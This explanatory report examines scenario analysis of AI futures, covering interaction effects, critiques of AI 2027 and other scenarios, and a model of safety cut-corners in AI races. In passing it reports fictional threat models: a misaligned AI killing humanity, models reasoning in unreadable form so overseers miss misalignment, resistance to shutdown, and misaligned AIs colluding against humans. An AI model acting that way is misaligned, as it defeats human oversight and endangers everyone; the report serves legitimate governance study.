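# Scenario analysis of AI futures: following combinations of developments instead of listing single consequences

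## What are a branch, a combination and a one-step analysis?

Scenario analysis means describing several courses that events could take, usually so that a government or firm can test its plans against each one. Military planners developed it in the 1950s, an oil company made it famous in the 1970s, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody knows how capable AI systems will be in 2030, who will control them, or whether states will agree to limit them, and the answer to any one of these questions affects the others. A common complaint is that writers on the future of AI ignore this dependence and name one change, such as AI taking over office work, state one consequence, such as unemployment, and stop there.

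A *development* is an uncertain change, such as an international limit on computing power. A *scenario* is a description of a course of events or an end state that could happen, with no claim that it is likely. A forecaster states how likely something is, such as a 30 per cent chance of a treaty by 2030, and others can later score that forecast. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives the standard definition of a scenario in its *Annex I Glossary*. It is a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions, and is neither a prediction nor a forecast.

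Official work on AI follows the same rule. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote for the OECD, gives none for its four, which range from progress stalling to progress accelerating. A minister therefore can't learn from the UK report which scenario to prepare for first. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, treats the two activities as complements for this reason. Most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which group of scenarios is likelier.

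The practice began with Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to Millett in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, he convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to different outcomes, some of them desirable. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) recommended the method for studying "events taken together" and for finding the points where a critical choice determines which way events go. The historian Turnbull (2022) recounts in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* that Pierre Wack, a planner at Royal Dutch/Shell, met Kahn in 1965. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes a first attempt that combined two uncertainties about the French energy market into four scenarios, which yielded only obvious and conflicting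 strategies. His team then studied what each oil-producing country would want to do. In September 1972, the team showed Shell's top management one family of scenarios with an oil supply disruption around 1975 and another in which supply somehow sufficed. The disruption came in October 1973. The scenarios may have had less effect at the time than the method's fame suggests. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them in the months after the presentation. Another historian, Bretton Fosbrook, has questioned whether they affected Shell's operations, though Turnbull concludes from Wack's papers that they influenced the company.

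### Trees and tables

A *branch* is one of the ways events can go from a given point. Tracing every branch from a starting point, and then every branch from each point reached, produces a tree. Nuclear engineers use a strict version, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines under *Event tree*. It starts from one event that challenges the plant, then splits according to whether each safety system works or fails, until every sequence ends in a safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core. Writers on AI use looser trees. Each scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has a main story and two endings, which makes a tree with a single fork.

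A *combination* is a set of states, one chosen for each uncertain development. It does not record the order in which the developments occur. Listing all the combinations produces a table.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, simplifies the Shell exercise by reducing the situation of 1972 to two questions: does the cartel of oil producers stay coordinated, and does war break out in the Middle East? The answers give four combinations, one of which is a coordinated cartel and a war. That combination can come about when fighting breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel then imposes an embargo. It can also come about when there is a war and the cartel never responds. These are very different futures for an oil importer, but a table of the combinations puts them in the same cell.

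The order of developments also determines what can happen next. In the same model, an embargo needs a coordinated cartel, so if the cartel splits first, no embargo can follow. Something similar could be true for AI. Two futures might both include a limit on computing power and the spread of strong *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but differ in which comes first. An early limit might keep the strongest models from being built, but once models have spread, a limit cannot remove the copies already on thousands of private machines.

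A table is sometimes a better tool than a tree. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis* notes that the method is inefficient where many events must occur in combination, because the tree fills up with redundant branches. Each tree also covers only one initiating event. An analyst who cares about the joint state of ten developments in 2030, and has little idea of their order, will usually do better to start with the table.

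### How fast the numbers grow

With *n* yes-or-no developments there are 2ⁿ combinations, because each new development doubles the count. The number of possible histories grows faster, because order also matters. If each development happens at most once and no two happen at the same moment, two developments, A and B, allow five histories: neither happens, only A, only B, A and then B, or B and then A. In general, the number of histories is the sum of n!/(n−k)! over every k from 0 to n, where k is how many developments occur and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

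| Yes-or-no developments | Combinations | Ordered histories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 326 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,864,101 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 3.6 trillion |

Real exercises quickly reach these sizes. For its first set of AI scenarios, built in 2023, the Government Office for Science used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which made 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale, which makes 15,625 combinations. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, listed 14 features of an AI future with 47 possible values in total. Those make 15,116,544 combinations, far too many for a team to write a narrative for each.

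A scenario analysis should not try to follow every combination. Many contradict themselves, and others require too many unlikely events. A combination can be close to impossible even when each part looks reasonable on its own. Shell's planners, for example, had a "three-miracles" scenario in which oil supply kept pace with demand. The first miracle was finding enough oil. Wack reports that Shell's exploration staff saw a 30 per cent chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces at once. With three provinces and independent odds, the chance would be 2.7 per cent.

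### One development at a time

In a *one-step analysis*, the analyst changes one development, states its direct consequence and holds everything else fixed. This is a reasonable first step because it needs far fewer assessments than the full table of combinations. For ten developments, it needs eleven (one for the world as it is and one for each development alone) instead of 1,024.

Hua and Belfield made roughly this trade-off when they studied whether the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. They picked five variables, such as the speed of AI progress and the number of developers, which give 486 combinations. As Convergence Analysis notes, they then judged the law's effectiveness against each variable separately. That takes only 18 judgements, one for each value of each variable, but it misses any effect that arises only from two variables together.

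An example can measure what a one-step analysis misses. The outcome is an index of how concentrated the income from AI is, from 0 (spread widely) to 100 (one firm takes all of it). In development A, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, do most software work. In development B, cheap, strong open-weight models are available. The four index values are made up.

| | Without B | With B |
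|---|---|---|
| Without A | 30 (today) | 25 |
| With A | 50 | 20 |

A one-step analysis supplies three of the four cells. A alone raises the index by 20 points, and B alone lowers it by 5. An analyst who adds these effects to today's 30 expects 45 when both hold. The table has 20. The *interaction effect* is the part of a combination's outcome that adding up the separate effects does not predict:

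f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none) = 20 − 50 − 25 + 30 = −25

Here f(AB) is the index when both developments hold, f(A) and f(B) are its values when only one does, and f(none) is today's value.

One story that fits the numbers is that a few firms collect the income from software work while only they sell capable agents. Once anyone can run an equally good agent on a free model, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing and the income spreads out. If the owners of the computers collected the money instead, the last cell would hold a different number. The formula doesn't show which story is right, but it does show that they disagree about the last cell, which neither single effect determines.

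When B already holds, A lowers the concentration index by 5 points, from 25 to 20, whereas A alone raised it by 20. This is a *sign reversal*, in which a development raises an outcome in one setting and lowers it in another. In general, the effect of A when B holds equals the effect of A alone plus the interaction effect, which here gives 20 − 25 = −5. The sign flips only when the interaction effect has the opposite sign from the effect of A alone and is larger in size. If the last cell had been 35, the interaction effect would still have been negative, at −10, but A would have raised the index with or without B. The effect of B does not reverse in the example, but it grows sixfold, from −5 to −30, once agents do the work.

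Convergence Analysis gives an example without numbers. Many people would rather have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what human minds do, in twenty years than in five. They would also rather that AGI were easy to make safe. But these two preferred outcomes may not make the best combination, because if safety is easy, the benefits might outweigh the risks, and then sooner could be better. The preference about timing therefore depends on how hard it is to make AGI safe.

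Epidemiologists have used the same formula for decades, and their work shows that the sign of an interaction can depend on whether one adds or multiplies the separate effects. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies the formula to lung cancer. In its data, the risk was 0.11 per cent for people who neither smoked nor had exposure to asbestos, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone and 4.5 per cent with both. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline risk gives about 1.5 per cent, so the interaction effect is positive, at roughly 3 percentage points. When the effects are measured as ratios, the interaction is negative. Smoking multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos multiplies it by 6.1, which together would make a factor of about 53, but the actual factor was 41.

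VanderWeele and Knol point out that whenever two factors each affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying that two AI developments "interact" therefore tells the reader almost nothing unless the outcome and the scale are named. A sign reversal, which epidemiologists call a "qualitative" or "crossover" interaction, doesn't depend on which of the two scales is used. A move from 25 to 20 is a fall in both points and ratio, and it remains a fall under any rescaling that keeps the outcomes in the same order.

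### What counts as counterintuitive

People who argue for following combinations often promise counterintuitive results, so the word "counterintuitive" needs defining. *Counterintuitive behavior of social systems* (Forrester, 1971) made it popular in the study of policy. Forrester, an engineer who built computer models of cities and economies, argued that ordinary judgement leads people to wrong decisions when a system has many interacting parts. He may well be right, but being counterintuitive is a poor test of a result, because what surprises one reader will seem obvious to another.

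This report uses *counterintuitive* in a narrower sense, for a result that a list of single consequences would omit or give the wrong direction. The invented example qualifies. Its list would have two entries, agents raising concentration by 20 points and open-weight models lowering it by 5. Adding them predicts a rise of 15 points, but concentration falls by 10. The lung cancer figures do not qualify, even though the interaction is large on the additive scale, because both entries on the list point towards more cancer, and cancer did increase.

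A one-step analysis omits outcomes that only a combination of developments produces. Suppose that thousands of one-person software companies appear only when agents are capable and the models behind them are free. Neither development produces these companies alone, so an author who considers the two separately, however carefully, has no reason to mention them. A surprising outcome is not necessarily an omission. If agents alone pushed the index from 30 to 90, the result might surprise everyone, but a one-step analysis would list it first.

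## Do published analyses of AI's future stop at single consequences?

The complaint that published analyses stop at single consequences fits lists of risks well, because they usually give one consequence for each entry. A long scenario can follow dozens of consequences, each arising from the last, but it leaves out most of the other ways events could have gone. None of the people who make the complaint has counted how many publications it fits, so the only way to test it is to look at particular works.

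An analysis that changes one thing enormously and keeps the rest of the world as it is today may describe a world that could never exist, and a plan made for that world may do harm in the real one. This risk of error is a much stronger objection than incompleteness alone, since every analysis leaves things out.

### Who makes the complaint

In *Taking AI Seriously*, the programmer and blogger Borretti (2026) criticizes the advice programmers give each other about working with AI, because it usually assumes that the technology will stay as it was on the day of writing. Programmers first said that AI could finish a line of code but only a human could understand a whole project, and later that AI agents could write the code but a human had to clean it up. Borretti makes the same criticism of executives who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, but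 also expect the job market to carry on as normal.

*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes people who forecast well on a narrow measure but ignore the changes that the forecast event would cause. They predict an "incongruent" future, such as one with hospitals full of Covid patients and restaurants full of customers. The writer made this mistake during the pandemic, expecting countries with lockdowns to do much better than countries without them. The difference was smaller because people who read about crowded hospitals and knew somebody with the virus stayed at home without an order. Lockdowns therefore saved fewer lives than the writer had predicted, but they also did less economic damage, since many customers would have stayed away anyway.

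The post's main AI example is ChatGPT. The writer had followed AI progress but had not foreseen that a chatbot would suddenly bring it to the public's attention, which made it easier to ask governments for strong safety policies. A commenter says both mistakes show "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will react to a danger they can see.

The writer admits that this may all be hindsight, and part of the missing analysis had already been published. Early discussions of AI risk focused heavily on whether a superhuman AI could escape from a sealed computer, and the writer knew of nobody who had pointed out that companies might simply connect such systems to the internet for profit. A commenter replied that Sotala and Yampolskiy had discussed this financial incentive in 2015, and that Sotala had drawn a diagram of it in 2018. Another reader jokingly complained that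 the diagram was in chapter 22 of a book. Published analysis may therefore seem shallower than it is because few people read some of the deeper work.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, object to studying AI without the society around it. They imagine that physicists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s. The physics would have been the same as in 1945, but the Depression was driving people towards extremist movements, Germany was about to rearm and Japan had ambitions in China. Governments might have used the bomb early in regional wars, or its power might have frightened them into a new kind of diplomacy. Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't claim to know which, but argue that no one could have predicted the outcome from knowledge of the bomb alone.

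They propose writing one set of scenarios for AI and another for the society it enters, then "injecting" the AI scenarios into the social ones. Their example is software that groups research papers by topic and suggests collaborations between distant fields. In a university whose departments keep to themselves, few people adopt the software and it changes little. In a university that already rewards joint work, it speeds that work up. In this interaction, the university changes the size of the software's effect but not its direction. Even they do not always combine their two sets of scenarios. Their table of time horizons pairs small improvements in AI with reactive policy over the next five years, and transformative AI with fundamental social change after fifteen years. It has no row for transformative AI that arrives while policy is still reactive.

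The introduction to *AI 2040*, a long scenario from the AI Futures Project dated July 2026, claims that most AI policy proposals fall apart when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed. *AI 2040* calls this test "scenario scrutiny" and attributes its rarity to incentives. Advocates who apply the test to a favourite policy may find embarrassing problems, and applying it to a rival's policy takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain.

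### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the complaint about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a much longer work than any list of risks. It tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and surpass humans at every task during 2027. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival, DeepCent. The AI that ends up in control, Consensus-1, is *misaligned*, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

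Buterin published his objection in July 2025, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with replies as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin accepts the scenario's fast pace for the sake of argument, but objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences "stay in roughly the same place". A chart in the same scenario shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin thinks a civilisation with such medicine could also protect itself against a designed virus. Better air filtering might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Buterin estimates that the combined factor of 18 would be enough to stop even measles from spreading.

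He argues similarly about hacking, where AI could find a program's faults before its release, and about persuasion, where people could use their own AI to check what a more powerful one tells them. He doesn't promise that humans would win, but the risk that an attack might partly fail could be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. The defence also depends on local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control and can't disable at once by hacking, and on people still wanting to defend themselves.

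Kokotajlo replied that he saw no contradiction. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies buy, join with or crush their competitors. The new medicine exists, but the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent develop nearly all of it, and they would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans.

This answers the charge of contradiction but concedes that Buterin had found a missing step, even if filling it in does not lead where he expected. Whether anybody can resist depends on the disappearance of rivals, which by Kokotajlo's account the racing ending doesn't really discuss. He also thinks a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story, and recalls that the authors were under pressure to keep it simple and short.

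The remaining disagreement is about a combination of conditions. Kokotajlo grants that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular attack. But he fears that a rival six months behind would lose, and he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expects making its AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months, which would leave it too far behind to help.

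Other commenters dispute both conditions. Tom Davidson thinks a six-month delay is tolerable because an AI would need years to build physical infrastructure and take over. Lukas Finnveden doubts that several companies would be safer than one if all their AIs were misaligned, since the AIs could overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson replies that one AI might do better by betraying the others to the humans.

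The missing step matters for policy. Many people oppose open-weight models because they think that defence is hopeless and that safety therefore depends on a well-meaning company getting far ahead. Buterin answers that defence is hopeless precisely when one company is far ahead. If several actors keep pace, wide access to strong models also gives defenders the tools they need, so restricting access could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Kokotajlo agrees that hostility to open models becomes riskier, but accepts little else in Buterin's account of how people could defend themselves.

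He challenged Buterin to write a rival story ending around 2035, with a page on the defences that people start building now, a page on where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and up to three pages on what follows. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the defensive AI and when. This use of scenario scrutiny is a fair test of Buterin's plan but a less fair test of his criticism, because a reader can show that a story lacks a step without being able to write a better one.

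*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, explores the question. It starts from the state of the industry at the beginning of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead, and puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. It also changes what happens when OpenBrain tries to shut down its misaligned model, Agent-4. This adds a branch, but it changes two things at once. Readers get only the cells of the two-by-two table with neither change and with both, so they can't tell how much either change contributed.

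### What a list of risks leaves out

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is a good example of a careful list of risks that could affect whole societies or economies, following the definition in the European Union's AI Act. A search of three academic databases found 1,452 distinct documents. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents, and a closer check left 86. These yielded 13 categories of risk, such as loss of control, discrimination and the concentration of power, and 50 sources of risk, such as the ability to automate jobs.

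Most of the entries trace only one step from cause to consequence. For example, the ability to automate jobs can lead to job displacement, economic disruption and inequality, and AI that is good at recognising patterns could worsen financial bubbles. The entries do not cover how governments respond to the unemployment, or how traders behave once they know that everyone else is using the same software. The taxonomy's 13 categories make 78 pairs, but it does not map how the two risks in any pair affect each other. It does warn in general terms that the risks are interconnected and might amplify one another, and one of the 50 sources is "combination failures", in which regulatory, management and operational failures together cause harm. The researchers plainly knew about combinations, but the list format only let them include combinations as another entry.

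The gap matters when someone uses the taxonomy to set priorities, which is one of the uses the researchers suggest. Its sources of risk include "terrorist access" to powerful AI and "winner-take-all dynamics", in which a few organisations gain most of the advantages. A ban on open-weight models might reduce the danger from terrorists but strengthen those few organisations. An official who considered each entry separately could approve the ban for the first effect without noticing the second. The Centre for Future Generations considers both, stating that open-weight models enable innovation and prevent power from concentrating but require strong defences.

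Even so, one advantage of lists over longer analyses is coverage. This matters because a method that combines developments can't add one that was left off the list. The 13 categories include harm to animals and the possible suffering of AI systems, which an author telling a story about a race between two superpowers could easily forget.

Lists are also easier to check than stories, because another team could repeat the search and apply the same criteria to see whether it gets similar categories. Nobody can repeat the writing of a story in this way. The team might well find differences, because the researchers chose their search terms after a brief, unstructured look at the literature and based this first version on a rapid review of the 86 documents. But it would know where to look for the source of the disagreement.

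A list also needs fewer assumptions than a story. The claim that AI could help terrorists make weapons does not depend on which company leads in 2027 or who is president, while a story depends on all such details together. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance. The taxonomy commits to less than most lists, since it records what academics have written without judging whether any of it is plausible.

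The complaint is therefore correct about the taxonomy, but it applies more to how people use the taxonomy than to the work itself. The taxonomy also can't be used to judge how shallow the wider literature is, because the researchers excluded blogs and websites, where Borretti and the AI Futures Project publish. Academic work on combinations existed too. The researchers' introduction mentions a scenario by Kasirzadeh in which several AI risks converge in a "perfect storm" and destabilise society.

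### A tree with ten endings

A small decision tree takes up less space than a story and shows more alternatives. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) contains one with six questions and ten endpoints. Borretti distinguishes two ways of aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AI with *intent alignment* reliably does what its operator wants, while one with *value alignment* follows an impersonal system of values.

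| Path through Borretti's tree | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| Directly from the present | Misuse Doom |
| Directly from the present | Butlerian Jihad |
| No ASI, and AI does not automate almost all jobs | Enduring Complementarity |
| No ASI, but AI automates almost all jobs | Permanent Underclass |
| ASI without alignment, fatal to humans | Classic Doom |
| ASI without alignment, survivable | Orion's Arm |
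| ASI with value alignment | The Singleton |
| ASI with intent alignment, one system | The World State |
| ASI with intent alignment, a few systems | Power Concentration |
| ASI with intent alignment, many systems | MAD World |

The descriptions of the endpoints go beyond single consequences. Permanent Underclass, for example, follows a chain of effects. AI does almost all the work, so people live on what they own or on welfare. Landlords and other owners of scarce things capture most of the gains unless the state reforms the economy. A person's position then depends on how much capital they had when the change came, and people have little reason to learn a skill.

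The branches, however, never rejoin. Each box in the diagram has exactly one arrow leading into it, except the present, which has none. Borretti mentions one loop in the text, but the diagram has no arrow for it. The Butlerian Jihad, named after a revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*, can take the form of an international agreement to stop developing superintelligence, and if the agreement fails, the world goes "back to the start". The diagram also can't show that the world would be different the second time, for example with better chips and less trust between the countries that broke the agreement.

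The branches also do not affect one another. The tree splits off Misuse Doom at the first fork, before any question about alignment. Yet Borretti writes that the AI in that future might be strongly intent-aligned, and so help its operator end the world. Progress on intent alignment would then make an AI less likely to act against its operator but more useful to an operator who wants to do harm, so its effect on safety depends on who the operators are.

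The number of superintelligent systems is another example. Borretti asks how many there are only if they have intent alignment. The tree therefore has no path to the future that Davidson and Finnveden discussed, in which several unaligned superintelligences might conspire against humans or betray each other. Borretti also asks about full automation only if superintelligence never arrives, although almost all jobs could disappear several years before it does.

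Five of the six questions have two answers and one has three, so asking them all independently would give 96 combinations. Many would make no sense, such as successful alignment of superintelligence in a world that has none. Borretti was right to cut most of them, but the tree does not show which ones he removed as impossible and which he left out to keep the drawing simple.

The order of the questions is also a choice. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) also reduces the future of superintelligence to six nested questions, but a different six from Borretti's. It asks early on whether the *takeoff*, the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence, is hard or soft. If it is soft, it then asks whether one global power emerges, and if so, whether that power is benevolent. Borretti has no question about the speed of the takeoff; his "takeoff severity" is about whether an unaligned AI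 kills people. A reader using Bess's tree would watch for a sudden jump in ability, while a reader using Borretti's would watch for progress in alignment. Neither tree shows how a sudden jump changes the chance of alignment.

The complaint that published analyses stop at single consequences holds for about half of what this form does. Borretti shows more than one endpoint and follows consequences within an endpoint, but he does not follow how one branch influences another.

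### How a long story follows consequences

The complaint that published analyses stop at single consequences looks weakest against long scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which each development leads to others. By mid-2026 in that scenario, American controls on chip exports have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. China's leader responds by merging the country's AI research into a single effort under DeepCent and concentrating its chips at a protected site. DeepCent's models are still behind, so in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the trained parameters of an OpenBrain model called Agent-2. The American President puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage, because China has already cut the protected site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military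 forces around Taiwan.

Each government reacts to the other, and an earlier response determines whether a later one works, which a list entry such as "arms race" would not show. For example, the American attacks might have succeeded if China had left its chips scattered around the country on ordinary networks.

The way the story was written partly explains its depth. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, and then threw the draft away and started again. Writing period by period forces an author to start from the world that the last period produced, including how everyone reacted to events. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

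But the main story forks only once. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the racing ending first, by following the story where it seemed to lead. They then added an ending in which OpenBrain slows down, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They note that this was harder, since the situation was already difficult. Because they wrote the second ending to reach a good result, the two endings are not a sample of what could happen.

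AI 2027 mentions other forks without exploring the alternatives. Chinese leaders consider whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model. The American President receives a memo with options that go as far as nationalising OpenBrain, and puts off any major action. In March 2027, OpenBrain's models begin to reason in long strings of numbers that humans can't read. AI 2027 says that if AIs were still reasoning in mostly honest English at this stage, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Two possibilities at each of these three forks make eight paths, and AI 2027 follows one of them.

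They are open about this and describe the work as "one of many possible futures". They consider the later parts much less certain. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and they think progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower. When they published it, they thought 2027 was roughly the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035, and they have since moved some of their forecasts to later dates. A reader who takes the story as their central expectation will therefore expect its events sooner than they do.

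There are still good reasons to write a single path in such detail. The authors argue that describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and that concrete predictions let others judge years later who was right. The LessWrong writer who misjudged the lockdowns recommends scenario writing for a similar reason. Describing an ordinary week in a country with full hospitals will probably lead a writer to ask whether people still go to restaurants, which someone who works only with infection rates may not ask.

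Buterin's objection shows the limit of this defence. *AI 2027* was worked through twice, with help from more than 100 people, and still leaves out what happens to OpenBrain's rivals in the racing ending. Detail helps a critic find the missing step, but it also makes an incomplete story feel complete.

### A plan told as a story

The same group then spent most of a year on *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published in July. In this story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. It intends the effects described in the story as predictions of what would happen if they did.

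The story is therefore a test of one policy under favourable conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices, while everybody else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when there is a reason to. The story covers other countries' responses, which a one-step analysis of a treaty would omit, in much more depth than America's own choices. For example, the main story cannot show what happens if a new president follows half of the plan and then stops.

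Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists, among the common objections, that the Plan A scenario confuses realistic prediction with aspiration. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the advice, places the narrative halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and says the real future will probably be harder for humans to understand. The first objection is only partly fair, because Plan A does state which parts are predictions and which are aspirations. But the predictions depend on a long series of good American decisions, so most of them may never be tested.

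More than a dozen supplements accompany the story. One sets out the plan's assumptions, and another compares it with rival plans, including four named B, C, D and S. This partly answers the complaint, because readers can see what the plan depends on and what else a government might do.

A reader of the announcement, Csaba Tóth, still found a large gap. He had never seen such a detailed scenario and praised it for explaining how one thing leads to another, but he pointed out that the American government never simply takes over the AI companies. He thinks that the government has the legal power to do so, that the companies are unpopular, and that a candidate who promised a takeover could win more support than any rival with a more complicated policy. He also doubts that a deal with China is compatible with private ownership of the companies. If he is right, the omission undermines the main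 story, because the deal it depends on would lead to a takeover.

Authors can reduce this problem by writing several shorter paths, as the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) did in its five scenarios. CFG places them on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and tells each one year by year. The storylines have multiple possible endings, so readers can compare many outcomes and more easily spot a policy that works in only one of the five scenarios.

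Works like these follow chains of consequences, so the complaint that opened this report is wrong if it means that they stop after one. It is right in a narrower sense, because a long story follows what each event causes but includes little about what the same event would have caused in different circumstances. Readers need that comparison to find an interaction effect or a sign reversal. Writing more stories to provide it would be slow, since five yes-or-no developments make 32 combinations, and at the pace of *AI 2040*, one team would need about 32 years to write a story for each.

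## When does a combination lead somewhere its parts do not?

Scenario writers don't need a separate story for each of 32 combinations if most of them produce no surprises. The surprises tend to come from a few recognisable mechanisms. One slow stage can hold back a whole process, rivals can respond to a change, several shocks together can exhaust a reserve that would have absorbed any one of them, and a group can behave in ways that its members don't when alone. The evidence for these mechanisms varies in strength, from records of 100,000 programmers to a model whose conclusion is largely built into its assumptions.

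### Bottlenecks

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured a bottleneck in software development. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal records to see when each developer adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

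| Activity | Level after adopting all AI tools (without them = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that humans still do at the later stages, such as reviewing code. Their estimates fit an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means extra code adds little unless people also review more.

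A simplified version shows how large the interaction effect can be. Suppose that finished software depends equally on code, C, and review, R, each measured relative to today. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, output is (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling either code or review alone raises output by 21 per cent. These two effects add up to 42 per cent, but doubling both together raises output by 100 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 per cent if review stayed the same.

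Separate one-step analyses of AI that writes code and AI that reviews it would therefore each show a modest gain. Adding those gains together would badly underestimate the combined gain. The sum would have the right direction, but the error in size could easily matter to somebody planning for rapid AI progress.

The study is not a randomised experiment, and counting releases misses both any increase in how much each one contains and the software that companies write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise at all. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. If people's attention is the limit, automating code review would increase releases without increasing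 total use.

### Responses by rivals

A bottleneck can limit output even if nobody reacts to the new technology. Other interactions arise from people's reactions, and the most studied case is a race between AI developers.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

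Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, µ, is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety gains them little.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice, under three conditions. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

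Two teams with an enmity of 1, a µ of 2 and no information both choose full safety. Each expects to win half the time. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level, s, so it gains sε/2. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. Since s can't exceed 1, the gain never exceeds the loss.

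Private information changes this calculation for a weak team. It knows it will probably lose, and its own lack of safety matters only if it wins, so it has little reason to keep safety high. In this example, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team still wins, but sometimes its capability is also low, and so is its safety. The average risk of disaster is 33 per cent.

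With public information, the leader knows exactly how close its rival is. It cuts safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. Here, the leader sets safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The lead is smaller than 1 in three quarters of races, and the average risk rises to 42 per cent.

The formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
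|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

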